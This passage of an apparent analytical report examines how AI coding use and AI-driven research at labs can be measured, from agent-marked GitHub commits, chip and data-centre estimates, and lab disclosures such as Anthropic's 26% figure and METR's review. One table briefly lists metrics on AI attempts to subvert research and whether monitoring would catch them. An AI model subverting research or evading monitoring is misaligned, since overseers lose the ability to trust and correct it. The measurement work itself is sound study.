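Careless matching can introduce errors. "Assisted-by" lines sometimes credit a person. The registry entry for one nine-year-old utility links to a GitHub address that now belongs to an unrelated blockchain project. Including that project would have added 3,135 commits to the count, 273 of them with AI marks.

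Across the 5,682 repositories, the share of commits with a coding agent's signature rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Most of the rise came in February and March, when Claude Code's co-author lines spread, and the share changed little after that.

### One in six new public pull requests

The most current figures come from Amplifying's Coding Agents Index, which is updated daily. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026, December edition) reports that 17.5% of the public pull requests created on 30 November carried Claude Code's mark. In a separate sample of 1,990 recent pull requests, 16.9% had Claude Code's mark and 17.8% had at least one agent's mark.

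If 1.9 million marked pull requests a week are 17.5% of the total, developers and agents open about 11 million public pull requests a week, or more than 1,000 a minute. A sample of 1,990 therefore covers about two minutes of activity, and a burst from one automated system could shift the result.

Amplifying's other estimates for the autumn are higher. In October, 30.1% of public pull requests in 32 programming languages had an agent's mark, and Amplifying's *Agent Trends* gives 32.5% for samples taken up to 27 September. Sampling error for a share of 1,990 pull requests is only about two points, so the range of 18% to 32% must come from differences in timing and method. The 17.5% estimate is therefore too imprecise to show a trend of a few points.

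According to Amplifying's *Methodology* page, counts of work done through an agent's own bot or workflow are exact, while counts based on marks that an agent adds to its work, as Claude Code does, are estimates. Once these estimates reach the millions, they can vary by 30% to 40% between measurement runs.

The text of the December edition mixes new figures with old ones, so only figures with their own date are safe to use. It gives Claude Code's all-time total as 4.2 million pull requests, the same as in August, although Claude Code marked 1.9 million in the latest week alone. It also describes the rise from 18,800 a week in December 2025 to 1.9 million as 20-fold in six months, but the rise was 100-fold and took almost a year.

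The counts and shares together suggest that many pull requests from agents carry no mark. In early June, Amplifying's *Coding Agents* page showed 455,000 pull requests a week with Claude Code's mark, and the mark was on 13.2% of sampled pull requests. That implies a total of about 3.4 million public pull requests a week, which had risen to about 11 million by late November. The number without any agent's mark must therefore have roughly tripled in less than six months, and people are unlikely to have tripled the number they open by hand.

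GitHub's own figures are higher. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that, by GitHub's count, agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September, up from 17% in March. The September total was 110 million, more than ten times the monthly number of marked public pull requests that Amplifying's October counts imply. Most of the difference is probably private code, which outsiders cannot search. Nearly all the code at AI labs is private, including at Anthropic, which says that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September. GitHub sells a coding agent and benefits from a high number, but only GitHub can count both public and private pull requests.

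### Did Copilot and Jules lose their users or their marks?

Two agents nearly vanished from the index in November 2026. One was the Copilot agent and the other was Jules, Google's coding agent. The table shows Amplifying's counts of marked pull requests per week:

| Week | Claude Code | Codex | Devin | Copilot agent | Jules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early June | 455,000 | 125,000 | 8,291 | 16,869 | 56,720 |
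| From 17 August | 514,000 | 172,000 | 7,845 | 13,954 | 22,843 |
| From 26 October | 1,600,000 | 318,000 | 10,623 | 12,025 | 23,134 |
| From 23 November | 1,900,000 | 286,000 | 14,774 | 170 | 9 |

Amplifying's December edition says that the Copilot agent's decline is real because its counts are exact. The same sentence appeared in the August edition, when the weekly count was still about 14,000, so it does not address the November collapse. The counts are exact only in the sense that the search finds every pull request with the agent's mark. If the agent stopped leaving the mark, the count would fall to zero even if people kept using the agent.

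A broken signal is much more likely than a real fall in use. Rival companies make the two agents, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if both lost about 99% of their use in the same four weeks. Copilot as a whole has 4.7 million paying users. Amplifying also counts Cognition's agent, Devin, through its bot, and Devin grew over the same weeks, so the method did not fail for every agent. Amplifying labelled its Jules count exact for the week to 25 October but dropped that label in its November edition, which suggests that the way it identified Jules had changed.

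Amplifying's *Public Companies* page reports that the mark identifying Codex's pull requests stopped appearing in November 2025. Codex briefly looked absent from the index until Amplifying found a replacement signal.

The Copilot agent's slower decline before November is harder to explain away. Amplifying counted 45,000 of its pull requests a week in December 2025 and 12,025 in late October 2026. Copilot at Work, a site that tracks the agent's commits, showed them falling 51.5% over 30 days around June. In the 5,682 critical repositories, the agent's commits fell from 745 in March to 208 in July. But all three counts depend on the agent's own identity, so they don't separate people who stopped using Copilot from people who switched to a version that commits under the user's name.

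Anyone could test whether the November collapse was real by listing repositories where the Copilot agent was active in October and reading their pull requests from late November. If similar pull requests kept arriving under developers' names, the signal stopped working. The two agents had opened only about 2% of marked pull requests, so the error hardly affects the total, but it would badly mislead anyone comparing GitHub's or Google's agent with its competitors.

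### Scoring a forecast of 20% of commits

On 5 February 2026, O'Laughlin, Ontiveros and Nanos (2026) said in *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Claude Code wrote 4% of public GitHub commits. They forecast that, on its current trajectory, it would account for more than 20% of daily commits by the end of the year.

Conffab's *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) presents Paul Kinlan's count, in which Claude Code's share of public commits rose from about 0.7% of 27.7 million in the week of 29 September 2025 to 4.5% of 57.8 million in the week of 16 March 2026. The share was doubling about every nine weeks, so it looked reasonable at the time to forecast that it would reach 20% by about the end of July.

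Growth in marked commits then slowed sharply. Kinlan counted 2.6 million in that March week. *The AI coding tool index* puts the total for July at about 9.4 million, or 2.1 million a week. Amplifying counted 2.5 million in one week of August and 3.8 million in the week of 23 November.

Turning this into a share also requires the current number of public commits, and no count after March seems to exist. *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* (Campbell, 2026) reported GitHub's statement in August, and Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* gives a total of 7.4 billion commits a month. That total is about 30 times Kinlan's public figure for March, so it almost certainly includes private repositories, which would make it the wrong denominator. But if commits on the whole platform doubled in four months, public commits have probably at least doubled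 since March.

The table gives Claude Code's share under both assumptions. The middle row uses the growth in Amplifying's all-time total between its August and November snapshots. The last row uses the highest weekly count, which is nearly four times the following week's count and is probably a measurement error.

| Claude Code's marked commits per week | Public commits still at 57.8 million | Public commits doubled |
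| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.8 million (week of 23 November) | 6.6% | 3.3% |
| 7.25 million (average, 24 August to 2 November) | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| 11.5 million (week to 25 October) | 19.9% | 9.9% |

The best estimate is about 3%, lower than in March. Even the most generous combination gives just under 20%, so with less than four weeks left in the year, the forecast has almost certainly failed.

SemiAnalysis forecast Claude Code's share of commits, so the 17.5% share of pull requests does not show that the forecast was nearly right. Claude Code has about two marked commits for every marked pull request, while public GitHub as a whole has at least five commits per pull request. Many scripts and individual programmers commit straight to a project without opening a pull request, so Claude Code's share of commits is much smaller than its share of pull requests.

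SemiAnalysis could still be right about actual use, since some Claude Code commits are unmarked. If the true share were 20% and the marked share 3.3%, five of every six Claude Code commits would have to be unmarked. Nobody has measured how many are. But the 4% in the original forecast closely matches Kinlan's count of marked commits, so marked commits are the fair basis for scoring the forecast.

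### Why marks give a lower figure than style

Using a style classifier, Daniotti and colleagues attributed about 30% of American programmers' new Python functions at the end of 2024 to AI. More than a year later, only about 5% of public commits carried an agent's signature. Both figures can be roughly right, for several reasons.

Most importantly, agent signatures cover only some kinds of AI use. Code that a programmer accepts from an autocomplete tool or pastes from a chatbot normally has no signature. That was how most programmers used AI in 2024, and Robbes and colleagues found that very few projects used agents that year. A count of signatures at the end of 2024 would have been close to zero.

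The units differ too. Daniotti and colleagues counted functions, while a commit counts once whether it changes one line or ten thousand. Robbes and colleagues found that commits made with an agent's help are larger than commits people write alone. If agents marked 5% of commits and those commits were three times as long as the others, the agents' commits would contain about 14% of the changed lines.

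The samples also differ, since the 30% covers only American programmers and the counts of marked commits are worldwide. A style classifier can err in either direction, whereas marks produce few false alarms and err mostly by missing AI use.

Growth in marks can also exaggerate growth in AI use. Suppose an autocomplete tool wrote 30% of a programmer's code in 2025, and in 2026 she switches to an agent that writes 60% and signs every commit. The AI share of her code has doubled, but the marked share of her commits has risen from zero to nearly 100%. A vendor can cause the same distortion by changing how often its tool signs commits. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, signed almost nothing before February 2026 and then began signing about a million commits a month, which would look like a surge in use even if its users had not changed how they worked.

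## Purchases of chips and data centres

Private code carries no marks that an outsider can count, but the agents that write it run on chips, and chip sales leave records. *Compute* is the computing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. It gives an upper bound on AI use, because nobody can run more AI than their chips allow, while agent signatures give a lower bound. The research group Epoch AI publishes the most detailed estimates of how many chips exist, where they are and which companies use them.

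### From revenue to chips

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, reports its revenue every quarter but rarely says how many chips it sold. For its database Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the group estimates the number:

chips sold = chip revenue × share of revenue from that model / average price

Epoch AI takes the shares mostly from Nvidia's remarks to investors and the prices from press reports and analysts. For the GB200, a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, it uses a price between $33,000 and $42,000. At those prices, revenue of $10 billion would mean between 238,000 and 303,000 chips.

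To add up different chip models, the group converts them into *H100-equivalents*. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and a GB200 counts as 2.53 of them because it is rated for 2.53 times as many 8-bit operations per second. Most of the estimates have a 90% interval that extends by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

Later disclosures allow some checks. Nvidia's chief executive said that the company had sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips, about 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, about 15% too low. The Hopper check is weaker because, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the researchers raised their price assumptions slightly after fixing a bug in January 2026 and finding that their Hopper estimate was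 above Nvidia's figure.

The estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip was much further off. Epoch AI had inferred sales of about 2.5 million from the size of the data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic, and a note in its data said its researchers were "relatively confident" that the total exceeded 2 million. In March 2026, after Amazon disclosed its volumes, Epoch AI cut the estimate to 1.4 million. The original figure was about 1.8 times the revised one and had no uncertainty interval, though Epoch AI says it trusts its Amazon estimates least.

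A chip count can also be nearly right while the compute estimate is wrong. The January revision raised the estimated number of Google's own chips, called TPUs, by 5% but their computing power by 36%, because the researchers concluded that Google had switched to newer TPUs sooner than they had assumed.

Estimates of growth are more reliable than estimates of levels, because overestimating prices by 15% every year doesn't change the growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

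### From buildings to power

Chip sales don't show where the chips went. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to track individual data centres. Nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat, so a site needs cooling equipment in proportion to its power. Much of this equipment is on roofs or beside buildings, where analysts can count and measure the units and estimate how much heat they can remove. Company filings and permits for generators or substations give a second estimate of the site's power. Operators may install cooling months before the chips arrive, so these sources can show a site's potential capacity before it starts running.

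A data centre's reported power in megawatts can refer to the rated power of its chips, to its *IT power*, which also covers the servers and networking around them, or to the power of the whole site, which adds cooling and other overheads. A site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so mistaking one for the other changes the estimated number of chips by about a factor of two.

The largest AI data centre in operation is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has 946 megawatts of IT power according to Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of sites. According to a November report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, but the sites it tracks hold only a minority of the world's AI compute.

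### From owners to users

Cloud companies and other technology giants own most AI chips, and the leading AI labs rent many of them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* therefore credits a chip that OpenAI rents from Microsoft to Microsoft. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a separate set of estimates for the companies that use the chips:

| Lab | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% interval | Main basis |
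| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | power disclosed by OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | assumed share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | power estimated by OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | assumed share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | known data centres |

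The estimate of OpenAI's chip count is one of the firmest because the company disclosed that its capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts these figures into chip counts by assuming that OpenAI added chips in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them, after a delay of up to two quarters. It also allows a 10% chance that OpenAI meant whole-site power instead of IT power. As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by the hourly price of renting a chip. This gave 1.64 million chips for 2025, close to the estimate from the power figures, but for the end of 2024 it gave 506,000, compared with 384,000 from the power figures.

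The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. A memo from OpenAI to its investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or it may pay less for its compute. By Epoch AI's estimates of chip costs in late 2025, Trainium2 provided about two and a half times as much computing power per dollar as the GB200. A company's spending is therefore a poor guide to its compute unless the mix of chips is known.

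Computing capacity can also change hands without any chips moving. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. A satellite image would look the same before and after the deal. Researchers learned of it from the contract, and smaller rentals may never become public.

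These estimates are a year old, and the labs have grown quickly since. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with a cloud bill of $6.8 billion for all of 2025.

### Why capacity is not use

A lab can use the same chips to train a model, test research ideas, serve paying customers and run agents for its own staff. It can also switch between these uses without any change visible from outside.

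Reported spending is the best evidence of how AI companies divide their compute between research and *inference*, which means running finished models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used more than half of its compute for research and development in 2024, and that most of this went to experiments and other research instead of its models' final training runs. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference. Its reported cloud bill that year was $16.3 billion, so each half cost roughly $8 billion. Anthropic still spent most of its compute budget on research and training in 2025.

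A reported split between research and inference compute doesn't isolate the use that matters most for AI research automation, which is agents doing research inside the lab. An agent that runs experiments for OpenAI's researchers is doing inference, but an accountant could reasonably record that compute as research. If internal agents went from 2% to 20% of a lab's compute by displacing other experiments, the reported split might not change.

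### From megawatts to agent-hours

The calculation below estimates how much agent work a data centre with 100 megawatts of IT power could support if it were filled with GB200 chips.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 2,090 watts of IT power per chip | 47,800 chips |
| Racks | 72 chips per rack | 664 racks |
| Output | 120,000 tokens written per second per rack | 80 million tokens per second |
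| Agents at once | each agent writes 35 tokens per second | 2.3 million agents |
| Agent-hours per day | a quarter of the capacity runs agents, day and night | 14 million agent-hours |

The power per chip comes from Epoch AI's work on OpenAI. The number of tokens per rack comes from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which models a rack running Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with about a trillion parameters. The rack could theoretically generate about 640,000 tokens a second. The researchers compared their estimates with 111 real test runs of a closely related version of Kimi and concluded that chips reach only about 65% of their rated computing speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, which lowers the figure to 400,000.

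This figure assumes that the model reads 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes. Coding agents read much more, because they keep going back over files, test results and their own earlier steps. The number of agents depends heavily on this ratio:

| Tokens read per 1,000 written | World output on Blackwell chips, end of 2025 | Agents at once, 100-megawatt site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | 20 billion tokens per second | 7.6 million |
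| 25,000 | 6 billion tokens per second | 2.3 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million tokens per second | 190,000 |

The last column scales the 400,000 tokens per rack by the fall in the world total. The middle row is probably closest to real agents. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions, in which the model read an average of about 27,000 tokens per request and a maximum of 131,000.

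Several other assumptions could be wrong. Leading closed models may need more computing per token than Kimi K2.6, which would lower the number of agents. Providers also store the part of a session that the model has already read to avoid processing it again, which would raise the number. An agent writes nothing while waiting for a test to finish, so one site could have many more agents open than writing.

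AA-AgentPerf avoids some of these steps by measuring agents per megawatt directly. But it counts only the power of the chips, and a data centre's IT power is about 1.7 times the rated power of its chips. Multiplying the AA-AgentPerf result by IT power would therefore overestimate the number of agents by at least that factor.

Even 1% of the site's capacity could keep about 23,000 agents writing round the clock, so the upper limit is too high to rule out much. It can show that a small company with 2 megawatts is not running millions of coding agents, but it cannot distinguish ten thousand agents from a million at a lab with a gigawatt.

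### How the errors multiply

Each step in the chain multiplies the result of the one before, so the errors multiply as well. If three factors are each uncertain by 1.5 times and all err in the same direction, the result is wrong by

1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4 times

If the errors are independent, some will usually cancel out, and the combined uncertainty is a factor of 1.5^√3, or about 2.0.

One very uncertain factor can outweigh the rest. Suppose the effect of how much agents read is uncertain by 5 times, alongside the three factors uncertain by 1.5. With independent errors, the combined uncertainty is

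exp(√(3 × (ln 1.5)² + (ln 5)²)) ≈ 5.8 times

That would make the estimate of 2.3 million agents uncertain by a factor of 5.8 in either direction, giving a range of 400,000 to 13 million. Most of the uncertainty is in how much agents read. Knowing the other three factors exactly would only reduce it to a factor of 5, so a better chip count would hardly help. Data on how much agents read would help a great deal, and the labs have those data.

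Errors in these estimates are not always independent. If Epoch AI overestimates the price of Blackwell chips, it will underestimate both the world total and the number each owner has. This error mostly cancels in comparisons, such as Microsoft's share of all Nvidia chips, but fully affects absolute figures, such as how many agents Microsoft's chips could run.

### Idle chips, smuggled chips and better software

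Some chips that companies have bought are not running yet. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of them were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. Epoch AI's estimate that the five leading labs used less than half of the world's running compute depends partly on this delay.

Outsiders can't see how heavily the installed chips are used. They were probably busy in 2026, since the price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% by May, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that companies were not buying enough compute to meet demand. In a glut, more capacity would go unused, but estimates of capacity would not show this.

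Smuggling probably affects estimates of where chips are more than estimates of the total. A chip that Nvidia sells to a distributor who then ships it illegally to China still counts in Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its estimate of Chinese compute, so that estimate is too low. *AI chips* summarises Epoch AI's customs-based figures, which put 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. Customs records are of little use for tracking chips that smugglers declare as something else.

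The same computing power supports more use over time as hardware and software improve. Epoch AI estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips account for much of the difference, because memory often limits agents with long sessions, as *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) explains, and computing power measured in operations per second does not reflect memory. A forecaster who calculated the number of agents per H100-equivalent in mid-2025 and reused that ratio a year later would have underestimated capacity by a factor of about 1.8.

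Better software and smaller models add to this. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the price of a token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Lower profit margins may explain some of that fall, so it is an imperfect measure of efficiency.

### What compute reveals about ordinary firms

An insurer that uses a language model normally buys no chips. It pays by the token or by subscription, and the model runs in a data centre that serves thousands of other customers. Chip estimates include the insurer's use in a cloud company's total but give no way to trace it to the insurer.

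Some of this use isn't counted under the lab whose model the insurer chose. When Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud, Epoch AI probably leaves the chips that run them out of OpenAI's figure, and including them could raise that figure by up to 25%. Epoch AI does count the equivalent chips for Anthropic, since Anthropic pays for them. A table of compute by lab is therefore an inconsistent measure of which lab's models businesses use.

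Even very heavy use needs few chips. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* If they read 25,000 tokens for every 1,000 they wrote, that is about 890,000 written tokens per second. At 120,000 written tokens per second per rack, eight racks containing fewer than 600 chips would have been enough. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, so this would be less than 0.1% of its compute. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too low, the share would still be under 10%. A firm of 1,000 people who used AI as intensively as Meta's staff would need about six chips, which would be in another company's data centre.

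Compute could still limit firms' combined AI use, but only loosely. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's Blackwell chips could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second, and that demand was between 200 million and 4 billion. These ranges overlap too much to show whether there was spare capacity, let alone how businesses divided the total capacity. Payment records are far more informative about a particular firm.

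## What outsiders can tell about AI use inside the leading labs

Most of the signals covered so far don't work for the companies that build the strongest AI. The leading labs run their own models, so there are few vendor payments to track. They file few patents, keep nearly all their code private and have little reason to post jobs for people to introduce AI to their staff. Chip estimates give an upper limit on how much AI a lab could be running but don't show what it runs. The labs do publish some figures about themselves, and Anthropic published several in 2026. These figures can be used to test whether outsiders could have learned the same thing from public signals.

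### Fourteen metrics, two within reach

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed fourteen metrics for *AI research automation*, which is the use of AI to do parts of the work of building better AI. They sort the metrics by method. Sorting them by who holds the data gives a bleaker picture:

| Who could supply the figure | Metrics |
| --- | --- |
| Outsiders, by testing released models | scores on AI research tasks; comparisons of AI with people and mixed teams; tests for misaligned behaviour; falls in the compute needed to reach a given score |
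| Only the company, or people it lets in | staff views of their own productivity; AI's role in major decisions; how researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work; attempts by AI to subvert research; tests of whether monitoring would catch such attempts; lists of what AI may do without approval |
| The company's accountants | compute as a share of research spending |
| Outsiders, from public sources | number of researchers; distribution of compute between uses |

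The first row shows what released models can do, not how much a lab uses its unreleased ones. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that third parties start with the last row, where some public information exists. Researchers list their employers on LinkedIn, and reported spending gives a rough idea of where compute goes.

An outsider could estimate headcount by collecting the profiles that name a lab, sorting them by job title and counting the researchers each month. Chan and colleagues would exclude business and legal staff, as well as people who build products on top of existing models. Product engineers are hard to separate from researchers by job title, because some labs call both "member of technical staff".

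If a lab's models kept improving at least as fast as before while its number of researchers fell, that would suggest AI was doing more of the work. But a high or rising headcount is compatible with almost any level of automation. As long as some step still needs a person, such as choosing the direction of research, AI makes each researcher more productive and so more worth hiring.

For compute, an outsider would start from a total like those Epoch AI publishes and divide it among training, experiments, paying customers and the lab's own agents. Faster growth in compute for the lab's own agents than for customers would be telling, since ordinary company growth would raise both. Spending figures are too coarse to show this, as Anthropic's own disclosure suggests. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок*, reported for a Ukrainian news site that more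 than 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering at the company in August 2026. By the earlier estimate of 2.3 million agents per 100 megawatts, they would need about 1.3 megawatts, or 0.1% of the 1.4 gigawatts that OpenAI attributed to Anthropic.

Even if Anthropic's internal models need ten times as much computing per agent, running the agents would take 1% of the total, far less than the error in any outside estimate of that total. The experiments that the agents launch surely use much more, but outsiders can't tell them apart from experiments that people launch.

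Companies can easily calculate compute's share of their research spending, but the figure is hard to interpret, even for them. Suppose a lab spends $8 billion on research compute and $2 billion on staff and everything else, so that compute's share is 80%. If the lab doubles its compute spending to train larger models, the share rises to 89% with no change in how much of the research AI does.

### What "over 90% of code" counts

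In its October 2026 filing to go public, Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September. It was not the company's first such figure, and Google has published one too:

| Date | Company | Share written by AI | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | "pretty much 100%" of code | post on X by the head of Claude Code |
| Early 2026 | Google | 50% of new code | Alphabet's earnings call |
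| Mid-2026 | Anthropic | over 80% of code entering production | company post |
| Mid-2026 | Anthropic | over 90% including scripts and experiments | leadership's estimate |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | over 90% of code contributions | securities filing |

Claude's share almost certainly did not fall from nearly everything in January to 80% by the summer and then recover, as Anthropic's rows would suggest if read as a series. Production code, all code and code contributions are different totals, and the January figure was one manager's description of his colleagues' work. That manager, Boris Cherny, told Fortune (2026) much more about himself than about the company. He had written no code by hand for over two months and had submitted 49 pull requests in two days. Fortune's headline extended the 100% claim to OpenAI, but that is too informal to compare with Google's number.

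The mid-2026 figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a post on its progress towards AI that designs its own successor. According to The Decoder, the post put Claude's share of production code in the low single digits before the company launched Claude Code in February 2025. In the GitHub data, however, Daniotti and colleagues' classifier attributed about 30% of American programmers' new Python functions to AI at the end of 2024. Engineers at an AI lab are very unlikely to have used AI only a tenth as much as other programmers. Anthropic probably counted only code that it could trace to Claude, which would leave out anything an engineer pasted from a chat window. If so, part of the rise from a few percent to over 80% came from engineers switching to a tool that leaves a record.

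A share above 90% also has almost no room to grow, so it can't show whether AI use is still increasing, but output per engineer can. According to the same post, Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. However, agents can produce code with little effort, so eight times the code may represent much less than eight times the progress.

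### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

The 26% figure is more ambitious because it covers research as well as code. It comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the company published in September 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026):

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work logs, Slack messages and other documents.
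2. It organised them into a tree of 542 headings, of which 378 are the most specific categories. That is about 40 tasks per specific category.
3. Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI takes part.
4. A separate Claude model assigned each one a level on a scale that Epoch AI devised, from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI works with no human involvement).

At AL4, the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading" the work. About 26% of the work was at that level in August, up from under 1% in February. In August, none had reached AL5, and over 90% was at least a collaboration between Claude and staff.

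An obvious weakness of the method is that Claude both does the work and judges it. A separate copy of Claude has no information about which answer the company would like, but it may miss the same things as the first, such as a correction that an engineer made in conversation and never wrote down. The task list also dates from July. February's work is harder to rate against it than August's because some of the tasks may not have existed in the same form in February.

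The size of the jump also needs care because a task counts only once it passes the AL4 line, so many tasks can cross at about the same time. If the extent of AI's involvement varies across tasks along a bell curve, a rise from 1% to 26% above the line means the whole curve moved by about 1.7 standard deviations. The same movement would have taken the share of tasks that are at least collaborative from about a third to 90%. Over the same six months, the first share rose 26-fold and the second would have risen less than threefold. The change was large on either measure, and I would quote them together.

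Anthropic released the index with a snapshot of its compute for one week in July. Between 6% and 12% went to safety, depending on the type of research. A single week can't show a trend, but it is a start on reporting a metric that Chan and colleagues rated as highly sensitive, because it reveals how a lab's resources compare with its competitors'.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

From August to October, Anthropic also let researchers from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study benchmark scores, training data and staffing records and interview about 15 employees. The researchers did not get to use the unreleased models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026, Associated Press) reports that METR takes no payment for this work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

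METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The result depends a good deal on the analysis:

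| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty varies | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other labs included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

The figure of 1.4 comes from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), and most of the other figures come from *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Brinsa adds that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, and that a slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 may make the later increase look larger than it was.

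METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the speed-up. It subjectively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026 and a smaller part in late 2025. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### What was visible from outside

By Anthropic's own measure, the share of its research that Claude led rose from almost nothing in February to 26% in August. None of the public signals measures that share, so nobody could have worked out that figure from them, though they might have shown that something was changing.

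Headcount would have been a misleading or uninformative signal of AI use. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the company's speed-up, so an outsider waiting for the number of researchers to fall would have seen no sign of AI's contribution. Job advertisements are no better, since a fast-growing lab advertises whether or not AI does a quarter of the research. The marks that Claude Code leaves on public GitHub show how much Anthropic's customers use it. Anthropic's own public repositories could show something about its internal use, but they contain only a small and unrepresentative part of its code.

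Revenue did appear to accelerate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, and Todd found that much of the acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total.

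If one company has revenue of 4 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another has revenue of 1 and grows 10-fold, their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second. The total grows faster in the second year even though neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd thought it was too early to tell whether AI as a whole had sped up.

The pace of model releases was a better clue. The clearest public sign of faster progress was Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, which was a big enough jump that one analysis was titled *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. But Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than AI, and said it had interviewed the people involved to confirm this. It also called this claim "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly".

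Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an outsider tracking only released models could reasonably have seen one jump and no change in the underlying rate. The unreleased models that Anthropic used internally make a lasting change look more likely. METR dated each of these models by the day it became available to most employees, which outsiders don't know.

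Outside estimates were low. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up from AI at 1.6 times for engineering work and about 1.15 times for AI progress. It estimated a larger engineering speed-up at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and a much smaller one at Google DeepMind. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the labs closely, had expected progress to speed up by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

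Mowshowitz had expected one and was surprised that others were surprised, because the labs had been saying as much for months. I think that is roughly how outsiders could have known. The people who came closest had mostly believed what the companies told them rather than inferring it independently.

### Which way a lab's figures lean

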